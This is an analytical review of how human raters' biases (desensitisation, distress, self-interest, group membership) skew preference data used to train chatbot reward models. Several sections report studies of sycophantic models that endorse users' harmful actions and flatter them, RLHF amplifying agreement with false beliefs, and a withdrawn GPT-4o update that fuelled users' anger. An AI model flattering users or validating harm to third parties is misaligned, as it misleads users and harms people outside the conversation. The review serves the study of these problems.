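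Whether medical training appears to blunt people's sensitivity to pain in others can depend on the comparison group. In *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* (Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues, 2021), 30 students from each of three stages of training and 30 people from outside medicine rated the pain in videos of faces. Students near the end of their training gave lower ratings than beginners, as the idea of blunted sensitivity predicts, but they did not differ detectably from the people outside medicine. The beginners' ratings were unusually high. In a second experiment, with 26 advanced students and 26 people from outside medicine, the ratings again did not differ, though the students had weaker responses in brain regions that react to other people's pain.

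The same experiments tested whether feedback corrects an estimate. After each rating, participants saw two numbers, the pain that the person in the video had supposedly reported and the average estimate of 20 medical practitioners. Half an hour later, they unexpectedly had to rate the faces again. They moved their ratings toward both numbers by roughly similar amounts. In the first experiment, those who doubted that the expressions were genuine relied more on the practitioners' estimate. So a report from the person in pain changes estimates, but observers may trust it no more than the opinion of other observers.

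Experience might affect how well a person tells more pain from less, or how much pain they need to see before they call it pain. *Facial Expression Overrides Lumbopelvic Kinematics for Clinical Judgements about Low Back Pain* cites research that found the second effect. People with high exposure to pain were just as sensitive to expressions of it but less likely to judge that someone was in pain.

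How much a raised bar matters to a developer depends on the rating task. Suppose an experienced rater cuts every estimate of harm by a third. If two equally useful outputs have harms of 3 and 6, the rater sees a difference of 2 instead of 3, and the chance of choosing the less harmful one falls only from 0.95 to 0.88. In the neighbour example, however, the same cut removes the preference for the milder post. A pool of hardened raters might therefore rank harms well but still choose the wrong output when the more harmful one is also more helpful.

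### When observers imagine too much suffering

Members of the public often rate life with a disability or chronic illness as worse than the people living with it do. One likely reason is that the public imagines the shock of becoming disabled, and the things they could no longer do, without allowing for how people adapt over the following years. If so, these observers overestimate suffering, which is the opposite of the physicians' error.

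Health economists have argued for decades about how to handle this disagreement. Many health systems measure the benefit of treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less, by an amount that someone has to estimate. Suppose the public rates life on kidney dialysis at 0.4 and patients on dialysis rate it at 0.6. The measured benefit of treating these patients would then depend on which group the health system asked.

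| Treatment, per year of effect | Public's value (0.4) | Patients' value (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Restores a patient on dialysis to full health | 0.6 QALYs | 0.4 QALYs |
| Keeps a patient alive on dialysis | 0.4 QALYs | 0.6 QALYs |

Using the patients' rating raises the estimated value of keeping them alive and lowers the estimated value of curing them, so neither choice of rating favours patients in every case.

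Supporters of public values point out that the public pays for the health service and that anyone might come to need it. People who do not yet know which illness they will get may also be more impartial than those who already have one. They also argue that adaptation can hide a real loss. A patient who has given up on travelling or working may report being content, and a health service that took this at face value would see little reason to cure them.

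The case for using patients' values is that patients know what the condition is like, while the public is guessing. If the public guesses too low, the health service will undervalue years of life for disabled people. But patients may use the scale differently, for example by comparing themselves with other patients instead of with healthy people, in which case the same number would mean different things in the two groups.

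Countries differ on who should put a value on a health condition. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments the National Health Service should fund, prefers to have patients describe their condition and a sample of the public value it. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency has preferred valuations by people who have the condition.

A rater could overestimate one source of a person's suffering and underestimate another. Suppose someone who has just lost the use of their legs asks a chatbot what life will be like. A rater who overestimates how miserable that life will be may mistake a bleak answer for an honest one, and so underestimate the harm the answer does. A correction that assumes only that raters underestimate harm would not fix both errors.

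The dispute also matters for the choice of a benchmark. A rater's estimate of harm can be checked by asking the people affected, but someone who has lived with abuse for years may have adapted to it. Their low score would accurately reflect how they feel now but understate how much the abuse has harmed them or would harm someone new to it.

### Judging people who face the same hardship

Having suffered something can also make a person less sympathetic. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, studied how people judge someone who fails to cope with a hardship such as bullying or unemployment. People who had come through the same hardship judged the failure more harshly than people who had never faced it or were still going through it.

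They found that people who had come through the hardship judged someone struggling with it more harshly because they thought it easier to overcome than others did. This fits the excluded players' rosy memories of their mood. They were not harsher in general. When a person managed to cope, they judged that person more favourably than people without the experience did. Yet other people, when asked, expected those who had been through the hardship to be the kindest to someone who was struggling.

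This is consistent with the result that the excluded teachers sympathised more with Anna. They had been left out only moments before, and they were judging a victim, not somebody who had given up. Together, the findings suggest that an experience raises sympathy while it lasts and may lower it once the person has recovered. A rater who got over being bullied at school might be good at recognising bullying in a text but still approve of a reply that tells an unhappy teenager to toughen up.

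### Repeated exposure to harmful content

Professional raters may read abusive text for hours. In *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) tested in Poland whether such exposure dulls people's reactions. According to The Journalist's Resource (2017), 39 students read hateful comments from an online forum and 36 read harmless ones. All of them answered questions about how willing they were to accept members of minorities, for example as neighbours, and then rated the hateful comments. The students who had already read the hateful comments found them significantly less offensive and were also more prejudiced.

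One group in the experiment had already seen the comments once and the other had not, so the lower ratings could come from familiarity with those particular comments. Having both groups rate new comments would have been more convincing. It is unclear whether a rater who sees hundreds of different slurs a week would react the same way.

The team also ran two national surveys, of 1,007 adults and 682 teenagers. In both, people who often encountered hate speech found it less offensive. Among the adults, those who often encountered it were less prejudiced when the researchers held sensitivity to hate speech constant, a result the team could not explain. These surveys cannot show that exposure lowers sensitivity, since people who don't mind hate speech may spend more time where it appears.

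If exposure does increase prejudice, it can cause a weighting error as well as an estimation error. A desensitised rater may underestimate how much an insult hurts and also care less about the people it hurts.

Other research gives some support to the idea that exposure dulls reactions. Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, scanned people's brains and concluded that exposure to hate speech impairs the ability to understand others' pain. PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study reveals hate speech dulls brain's empathy responses* (2023) notes that the study's participants were few, young and alike in their education and politics. A systematic review, *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, cites findings that bystanders who often see hateful content tend to intervene less.

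But these people were readers or bystanders, whereas a rater's job is to judge. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) gave people a task closer to a rater's. They showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States eight invented social media posts each and asked them, as if they were moderators, how hateful the posts were and what should happen to them. A random half answered questions about free speech and extreme opinions before seeing the posts, and the other half answered them afterwards. Judging the posts desensitised people and made them less tolerant of extreme opinions and less supportive of an internet without censorship.

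So a short spell of moderating can both dull people's reactions and make them stricter about the rules. Which effect matters more for ratings probably depends on what the developer asks. Ratings of how offensive a post is would reflect the dulled reaction, while ratings of whether a platform should allow it might reflect the stricter attitude. Eight posts are far fewer than a professional sees in a day, and the experiment did not follow anyone long enough to show which effect lasts.

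### Distress and the rater's state

Raters can become distressed as well as desensitised. Most of the public evidence concerns people who moderate content or label it for safety. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise reports of repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily workloads, insecure contracts and little mental health support. They found much less evidence about people who choose between chatbot replies. Some of those people may also do safety labelling for the same contractors, and others may see distressing material in the comparisons, for example when a user writes about suicide.

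A rater's distress doesn't always change their estimates of harm. In Gleichgerrcht and Decety's study, physicians who found the videos more upsetting also tended to see more pain in them, with a correlation of 0.62. But physicians in the most emotionally demanding specialties, such as oncology, were more upset than other physicians without seeing more pain. Experienced physicians saw slightly less pain than their juniors but were just as upset. Raters who give low harm scores may therefore still be distressed, so a developer can't treat low scores as evidence that the work no longer hurts them.

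The effect of distress on ratings could go either way. If the empathy gap applies, a rater who is currently distressed should be quicker to recognise similar distress in others. If desensitisation dominates, the same work should lower the rater's estimates over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a way to write down either possibility. They start from the Bradley-Terry formula and let the reward depend on the rater's state s, which covers things like mood and attention:

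p_s(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

The reward model does not have s as an input, so it fits the average of these probabilities over the states raters were in when they chose. In the neighbour example, suppose a rater puts the extra harm at 3 when fresh, which is correct, and at 2 when dulled, and always gives it full weight. The reward gap between the accusation and the milder post is then −1 when the rater is fresh and 0 when dulled, so the rater picks the accusation 27% of the time in the first state and 50% in the second. If half the labels come from each state, the average is 38%. The reward model fits this with a gap of −0.47, less than half the correct size, even though the rater estimated the harm correctly for half the labels.

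This differs from the usual account of disagreement between raters, in which each person has a stable point of view. Here the same person would answer differently on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon. If the work pushed most raters in one direction, more labels would not help, as with any shared bias.

Their own hypothesis is that raters under lasting strain come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and put off any advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity" and derive five predictions from the hypothesis.

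| Subject | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The longer raters have worked with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation |
| Type of request | The style is strongest in replies about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in replies to neutral questions |
| Different models | Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on distressing requests |
| Validation and advice | Affected models validate much more than they redirect the user |
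| Borderline safety requests | Affected models more often offer support where others refuse |

Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others are about how finished models behave, which can have many causes. For instance, a company might make its chatbot warm on purpose because users like it.

The paper proposes an audit but reports no results. Researchers would give models 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects and borderline safety questions, and measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings. The planned pilot would compare three versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, from successive stages of training. The pilot can show whether the measures are reliable, but it can show little about human raters, because another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings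 for the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3 8B.

The hypothesis is also mainly about the user's comfort, and does not predict how strain would change ratings of harm to third parties. Strain could still affect those ratings indirectly. If a user is furious with a neighbour, unconditional validation may mean agreeing that the neighbour is a thief, and a rater who has come to prefer validation would reward the reply that does the neighbour more harm.

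A company that records who made each choice, and when, could look for such changes in its own data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count it against their hypothesis if choices stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Reward models are usually tested on how well they predict choices held back from training, but this test would not reveal the problem if the same strained raters had made those choices too.

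## Raters who share the user's interest, and harm to people outside the conversation

People tend to judge a wrongdoer more kindly when they themselves benefit from the wrong, which psychologists call self-interest bias. Chatbot users may have a similar bias when they rate replies about their own quarrels. A user who has hurt a friend benefits from a reply that excuses it, and the friend cannot rate that reply. Paid raters have less at stake, but they may still side with the user, whose account of events is usually the only one they see.

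### When someone else's wrongdoing pays

Bocian and Wojciszke (2014), in *Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Actions*, ran three experiments in which people saw someone break a rule or cheat for money. In one, at a university library, students owed fines for overdue books. A librarian waived the fine for some of them, chosen at random, and collected it from the rest. According to Bocian, she explained that her boss was away and that she knew the student a little.

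A few minutes after the students left, an assistant asked them to fill in a survey about university staff. The survey hid three moral adjectives (honest, fair and proper) among others such as "fast" and "lazy". On a seven-point scale, students gave the librarian an average moral score of 6.22 when she had broken the rules for them and 5.30 when she had followed them.

Students who paid may have marked the librarian down out of annoyance, so this comparison doesn't isolate leniency towards wrongdoing. Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke (2016), in *When Dishonesty Leads to Trust*, varied the wrongdoing and the observer's benefit separately. They had 113 students watch by webcam while another student, secretly working for the experimenters, did ten sums that she was supposed to solve without help. In half the sessions she solved four and then used her phone's calculator for the rest. Each correct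 answer earned 50 cents, either for her alone or for the observer as well.

Observers gave her a moral score of 6.69 when she was honest, 4.34 when she cheated and only she profited, and 5.70 when she cheated and they profited too. The penalty for cheating was therefore less than half as large when observers shared the profit, though they still rated her lower than when she was honest.

The observers then played a game in which they could entrust her with up to 10 zlotys, which the experimenter would triple before she decided how much to return. On average, they entrusted 8.57 zlotys to an honest partner who had earned them money, 7.54 to a cheat who had earned them money, and 5.52 to a cheat who had earned money only for herself. Bocian and colleagues conclude that cheating did not reduce trust when observers profited from it, but the comparison between the first two groups included 56 people,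 so a real drop of one zloty could easily have gone undetected.

The proposed explanation is that people come to like someone who helps them and therefore judge that person to be more moral. In the 2014 experiments, liking statistically accounted for the whole effect, while changes in mood did not. That alone is weak evidence, since people may also like someone because they think she is moral. The bias also disappeared when the experimenters first made observers dislike the wrongdoer, which is better evidence for the explanation.

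Self-interest may bias moral judgments through more than liking. Bocian, Myślińska-Szarek and Miazek (2024), in *Hypocrisy moderates self-interest bias in moral character judgments*, studied judgments of hypocrites and explained the bias by whether the wrongdoing helped observers reach a goal. A rater who wants the user to get what they asked for might be lenient for the same reason.

Two of the original experiments had only 40 participants each, but *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists* (Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports the same bias in six studies with 1,680 people. The bias appeared regardless of how much spare mental capacity people had, so giving raters more time to think might not remove it.

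In the library example and the webcam experiment, the wrong cost an institution a little money. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) studied a wrong with an individual victim in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*. Nearly 700 people were told, after an online typing task, that they had made almost twice as many mistakes as another participant. A "decider" then either unfairly took 25p from them and 75p from the better typist, or fairly did the reverse. The other typist did not exist, but after the unfair split participants thought they were judging someone who had favoured them at another person's expense. The bias appeared unless Lu and colleagues had taught participants about it beforehand.

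Imagining a benefit does not seem to have the same effect as receiving one. In *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias*, Bocian and Wojciszke (2014) asked 44 other students to imagine the scene in the library and predict how they would answer the survey.

| Librarian's decision | Moral score from students who experienced it | Moral score from students who imagined it |
|---|---|---|
| Waived the fine | 6.22 | 5.07 |
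| Collected the fine | 5.30 | 6.11 |

The students who imagined the scene followed the rules in their judgments and expected to think less of the librarian who broke them. In another experiment, 64 students judged imaginary decisions such as promoting a less qualified employee. Whether they imagined themselves or a named stranger standing to gain made no detectable difference. Paid raters can usually only imagine being the user, so these results give some reason to expect less bias from them. The results also suggest that raters who do have a stake will not notice its influence, so asking them whether they are biased would reveal little.

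### How often models take the user's side

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters its users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They calculated the endorsement rate by dividing the number of replies that explicitly approved of the user's action by the number that explicitly approved or disapproved. GPT-4o, one of the 11 models, labelled most of the replies.

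| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The rates for advice and harmful actions count only replies that took a clear side. This excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests, according to a preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). For the Reddit posts, the models had to answer only whether the post's author was in the wrong. When they could answer freely, they endorsed the author in 56% of the replies that took a side.

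Many of the prompts involved harm to someone outside the conversation. One Reddit user had hung bags of rubbish from a tree in a park with no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while a human reader pointed out that rubbish attracts vermin. The statements about harmful actions included lies, violence and invasions of privacy, although some of the actions mainly endangered the speaker. Models varied widely around the average for these statements, from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

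### Discussing a conflict with a flattering model

Cheng and colleagues then tested how people respond to such replies. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. Half, chosen at random, talked to a flattering version instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. The others talked to a version instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

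In two more experiments, 804 and 801 participants imagined they were the author of one of four Reddit posts and read a single reply that defended or criticised them. In one post, a man tells relatives that his wife is pregnant during Christmas at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage.

The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, in points on scales of about seven points.

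| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
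| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. People therefore gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to make amends to the person they had upset.

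The flattering model also mentioned that person less often, and was much less likely to encourage the user to consider that person's point of view. The model's instructions did not include this. It seems to have followed from taking the user's side, since it is hard to argue that someone behaved badly without discussing whom they hurt. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the narrower focus may have made people less willing to apologise, but this part of the analysis was exploratory.

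Few participants seem to have seen the flattery as a fault. About 7% of those who talked to the flattering model spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical model. If a developer asked these people to rate replies for fairness, their ratings might show much the same preference for flattery.

### Indifference or pleasure in agreement

People who took part as users rewarded replies that left out the absent person, but the reason is unclear. They may have cared too little about that person, which would be a weighting error, or they may have cared a normal amount but liked being told they were right.

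In the neighbour example, a rater who enjoys siding with the user and a rater who underweights the neighbour's harm could make choices that look the same. The public accusation benefits the user by 2 more than the milder post and harms the neighbour by 3 more. If the first rater gets 1 unit of satisfaction from siding with the user, they value the two posts equally, because 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. If the second rater gets no such satisfaction but gives the neighbour's harm a weight of two thirds, they also value the posts equally, because 2 − ⅔ × 3 = 0.

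An experiment could distinguish these raters by varying agreement and attention to the other person separately. Some replies would tell users they were right and describe how the other person probably felt, while others would agree but leave out the other person's feelings. If users gave lower ratings to the replies that described those feelings, a taste for agreement could not fully explain their preference.

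Another problem is that Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation, so their results don't show that users would prefer flattery to fair advice. They chose conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side, and nobody independently judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. Some of the people who gave the critical model a low rating may therefore have been right to do so.

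Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments that include a neutral model, which presents several perspectives without taking a side. Two of the experiments also include a model that challenges the user. Comparing the sycophantic, neutral and challenging models can show whether people reward praise or just dislike criticism.

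### Whether paid raters share the preference

Paid raters resemble the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who imagined a conflict more than those who discussed their own. Both groups preferred the flattering replies, and the margin was at least as large among those who imagined the conflict. This seems to contradict the library study, in which students who imagined a benefit did not show the bias.

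The tasks differed in ways that might explain this. The library students imagined judging someone else, while Cheng's participants imagined being criticized themselves, which may be unpleasant. Cheng's participants may also have agreed with the flattering replies. Cheng and colleagues picked posts on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the Reddit verdict, so the poster's behavior was probably at least partly defensible. A participant who thought the man at Christmas had done nothing wrong would rate the reply that said so higher.

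In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) distinguish raters who may prefer a supportive reply because they share the user's belief from those who may prefer it without sharing that belief. They conjecture, but do not test, that if shared beliefs matter a lot, the bias toward supportive replies should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the replies. The conjecture applies to some paid work, such as the project by Bai, Jones and colleagues, whose workers held the conversations themselves and chose between the replies.

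Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, analysed human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Sharma and colleagues did not measure harm to people other than the user.

Raters may also favour a user they like. Bocian describes experiments in which people judged strangers to be more moral when the strangers shared their social and economic views, or when they had seen the strangers' photographs more often. A rater could therefore be lenient towards a user with similar politics, even with nothing to gain.

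On the other hand, people with no part in a conflict are often willing to find fault. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, Reddit users and professional columnists endorsed the person asking in only 39% of the replies that took a side. Models also over-endorsed users when the researchers used online crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline. Paid workers can evidently recognise that a user behaved badly, but they may not prefer a reply that points it out, especially if their instructions tell them to put themselves in the customer's place.

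### How training enlarges a small preference

Even a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect on a trained model. Among people who discussed their own conflicts, flattery raised ratings of quality by 0.46 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who received flattery would give a higher rating than a random person who received criticism about 59% of the time. If raters comparing the two replies directly also chose the flattering one 59% of the time, the reward model would learn a reward gap of ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36 in favour of flattery, by the Bradley-Terry formula.

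Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(0.36/λ), where λ is again the strength of the drift penalty. The results below use invented values of λ and assume that the starting model flatters users half the time.

| λ | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

With a weak penalty, a model can flatter almost everyone even though raters chose the critical reply 41% of the time. This calculation assumes that all flattering replies earn one reward and all critical replies earn a single lower one.

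Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result, which does not need that assumption. They define sycophancy more narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Training increases it when agreement is positively correlated with the weight e^(r/λ) among the starting model's replies, where r is the reward. When the penalty is strong, the result simplifies to

change in share of agreeing replies ≈ p(1 − p) × gap / λ

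where p is the starting model's share of agreeing replies and the gap is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user. With a gap of 0.36 and a λ of 1, a model that starts at 50% gains 9 percentage points, while one that starts at 2% gains less than 1. A model that already corrects users reliably is therefore much harder to corrupt.

A reward model can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because the gap between the two rewards depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices. Suppose that for one request, agreement wins 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs of replies, and only 2% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.20 − 3.89)/10 = −0.21, so the reward model favours correction. A few replies that nearly all raters reject can outweigh a mild preference for agreement in the rest. This could protect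 third parties from flagrant harm, such as encouragement to attack someone, but it would do little to prevent milder harm, such as a friend never getting an apology.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed had a higher average reward. When they generated more replies and kept only the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on these questions and less common on the rest.

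In this test, optimisation usually favoured correction over flattery. The questions involved nobody outside the conversation whose interests could be ignored, yet reward models still sometimes favoured agreement. Indifference to other people is therefore not needed to explain that preference.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when the user only hints at a belief. The penalty also might not help third parties, because a model could correct the user's facts about a quarrel and still ignore the other person involved.

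### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered the problem in a product in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled their anger. Its training had included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

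OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not report how much each change contributed. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had a small group of users try it, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision.

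This evidence is about users, who rate replies to their own requests, and not about paid raters. If OpenAI's explanation is right, its main reward signal rewarded flattery less than user feedback did, but OpenAI does not say whether that signal came from paid raters. The concerns it published were about mental health, emotional reliance and risky behaviour, not harm to the people users were angry with.

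Experiments in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) also suggest that a developer's reward model need not reproduce users' preferences. The researchers tested for a preference for replies that take decisions away from users, for example by telling them what to value. They generated several replies to each prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected the one that scored highest on a reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Raw user feedback suggested a preference for replies that take decisions away from users, but the reward model did not show a strong one. The prompts were artificial, and the harm studied was to the user rather than to other people.

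None of these studies scored preference data for effects on third parties. Cheng and colleagues did label their conversations for whether a reply considers another person's point of view, and two experts who checked 100 of those labels agreed with 85% and 94% of them. To measure effects on third parties, a developer could apply the same labels to pairs of replies that paid raters have already compared, and select pairs in which both replies agree with the user equally but only one considers the other person. If raters tended to choose the reply that left that person out, penalizing agreement would not correct the bias.

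## How members of a targeted group rate content compared with other raters

Matched raters belong to the group that an item attacks, demeans or endangers, so they are closer to the harm than other raters. If raters underestimate harm to other people, or give it too little weight, matched raters should score such items as more harmful than other raters do. Most studies of this question use comments from social media and news sites rather than chatbot replies. Matched raters often give slightly higher harm scores, but for several groups the other raters give higher scores.

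### Three pools rating the same comments

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, an early large test, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35 rate the same 25,500 comments from news sites. The raters in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in the control pool as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither group. Five people from each pool rated every comment, for 382,500 ratings in all.

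The study's design probably made the rater pools look more alike than the groups they came from. A contractor gave candidates 50 screening questions, explained the answer whenever they got one wrong, and rejected anyone who scored below 75%. The researchers kept ambiguous questions about the two groups out of this test, but passing it still required candidates to share the same general idea of toxicity. The researchers also limited how much toxic material raters would see, so only 30% of the comments scored above 0.6 on Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity detector. This left fewer hard cases for the pools to disagree about.

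The table shows the odds that the control pool applied each label, divided by the odds for the other pool. A ratio below 1 means the control pool applied the label less often.

| Label | Control pool relative to LGBTQ pool | Control pool relative to African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
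| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Nine of the ten ratios are below 1, as the hypothesis predicts, but most are very close to 1. The ratios for threats are further below it. If African American raters called a comment a threat 2% of the time, a ratio of 0.714 means that control raters would do so 1.4% of the time. The one ratio above 1 is for insults, where control raters were slightly more likely than African American raters to call a comment insulting. The ratios cover all 25,500 comments, including the many that were not about the raters' own group, so they don't only compare members of a targeted group with other raters.

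Small average differences can hide large disagreements about particular comments. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity score differed from another pool's by at least a point on the four-point scale. The control pool's average was higher about as often as it was lower. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because an average of five ratings is unstable. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two sets of five raters from the same population would differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. Goyal and colleagues had only one control pool, so they could not check how often two similar pools disagree.

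They found that 71% of the comments with large differences between the pools' average ratings mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of the comments with identical averages. They recommend using specialised pools for comments that mention identity. The contrast is weaker than it looks because two thirds of the sample was chosen for mentioning one of the two groups. A random selection from the sample would therefore contain about 67% such comments, almost as many as the 71%. The low figure for identical averages may come mainly from bland comments that nobody found toxic.

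On the comments where the pools disagreed most, the control pool rated an average of 7.2% as toxic, compared with 4.5% for the African American pool. In the comparison with the LGBTQ pool, the control pool rated 6.6% as toxic and the LGBTQ pool 5.3%. One comment sarcastically remarked that a man wasn't brown enough to count as a terrorist. All five control raters called it toxic, but no African American rater did, presumably because the African American raters took it as a criticism of racism. Another comment insinuated that a news story had hidden the fact that a killer was black and the victims white. Every African American rater called it toxic, and no control rater did. Four of the five control raters, but no LGBTQ rater, objected to a comment by someone who was afraid for the gay members of their family. In these examples, control raters overlooked an insinuation but also condemned people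 who sided with the targeted group.

### Attacks on the rater's own group

A more direct test is to select only the posts that attack a group and compare that group's ratings with everyone else's. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, using an existing set of 135,556 labels from 8,472 online workers, who had marked social media posts as hateful, not hateful or uncertain. They could compare raters who shared the targeted characteristic with raters who didn't, for 29 characteristics covering age, gender, race, religion and sexuality.

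They describe each comparison with two numbers. Prevalence is how often the two sets of raters give different labels, and intensity is how one-sided those differences are:

prevalence = (higher + lower) / all comparisons

intensity = (higher − lower) / (higher + lower)

"Higher" counts the comparisons in which the matched rater's label is more hateful than the other rater's, and "lower" counts the reverse. If the labels agree in 80 of 100 comparisons, and the matched rater's label is higher in 15 and lower in 5, prevalence is 20/100 = 0.2 and intensity is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5. Intensity is +1 if the matched rater gave the more hateful label in every disagreement, and −1 if the other rater always did.

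Giorgi and colleagues found detectable differences for 16 of the 29 characteristics, using a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. Matched raters saw more hate in 10 of the 16 and less in 6. Sixteen coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time, so this is weak evidence that matched raters generally see more hate. Most of the differences were mild, with an intensity of no more than 0.25 in either direction. An intensity of 0.25 means that matched raters give the more hateful label in 62.5% of disagreements. Differences were much larger for a few groups, including transgender people, older people and Mormons.

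Other characteristics of raters mattered about as often as membership of the targeted group. Of the 1,950 possible pairings of a rater characteristic with a target characteristic, 46% showed a detectable difference, compared with 55% of the matched comparisons. Older raters generally saw more hate than others, and young adults saw less. Transgender women disagreed with other raters in only 16% of comparisons about posts attacking gay people, but gave the more hateful label in 96% of those disagreements (an intensity of 0.92). So people can be particularly alert to attacks on a group close to their own, and a study that counts them as outsiders will understate the effect of that closeness.

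*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence against the hypothesis. In the study, 828 Americans rated 6,822 items built from machine-written posts about eight groups. Three members of the targeted group and three other people rated each item, all judging whether the post would be toxic to that group. The team calls it "missed harm" when the other raters find a post harmless but the group's members find it toxic, and "amplified harm" when the reverse happens.

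The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and amplified harm was more common than missed harm.

| Group the posts were about | More common disagreement |
|---|---|
| Women, LGBTQ people, Jewish people, Black people | Amplified harm |
| Asian people | Missed harm |
| Latino people, Mexican people, Muslims | Roughly balanced |

With three raters on each side, some disagreement is inevitable. If every rater in both groups had a 20% chance of calling a certain post toxic, the two majorities would disagree about it 19% of the time. But chance does not explain why amplified harm was the more common kind of disagreement. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive about some of these groups and so overestimate the harm. If they are right, a developer who raised all ratings to protect targeted groups would make most of these errors worse, though the change would improve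 ratings of posts about Asian people.

The two errors are named on the assumption that matched raters are right. Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating matched raters' ratings as the gold standard, but they did not measure how the posts affected anyone. The matched raters may have got used to some kinds of insult that the other raters were right to object to.

Unlike the other two studies, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used conversations with a chatbot. It reports that ratings were more sensitive when raters belonged to the group that testers had tried to make the chatbot attack.

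### Experience of abuse and beliefs about it

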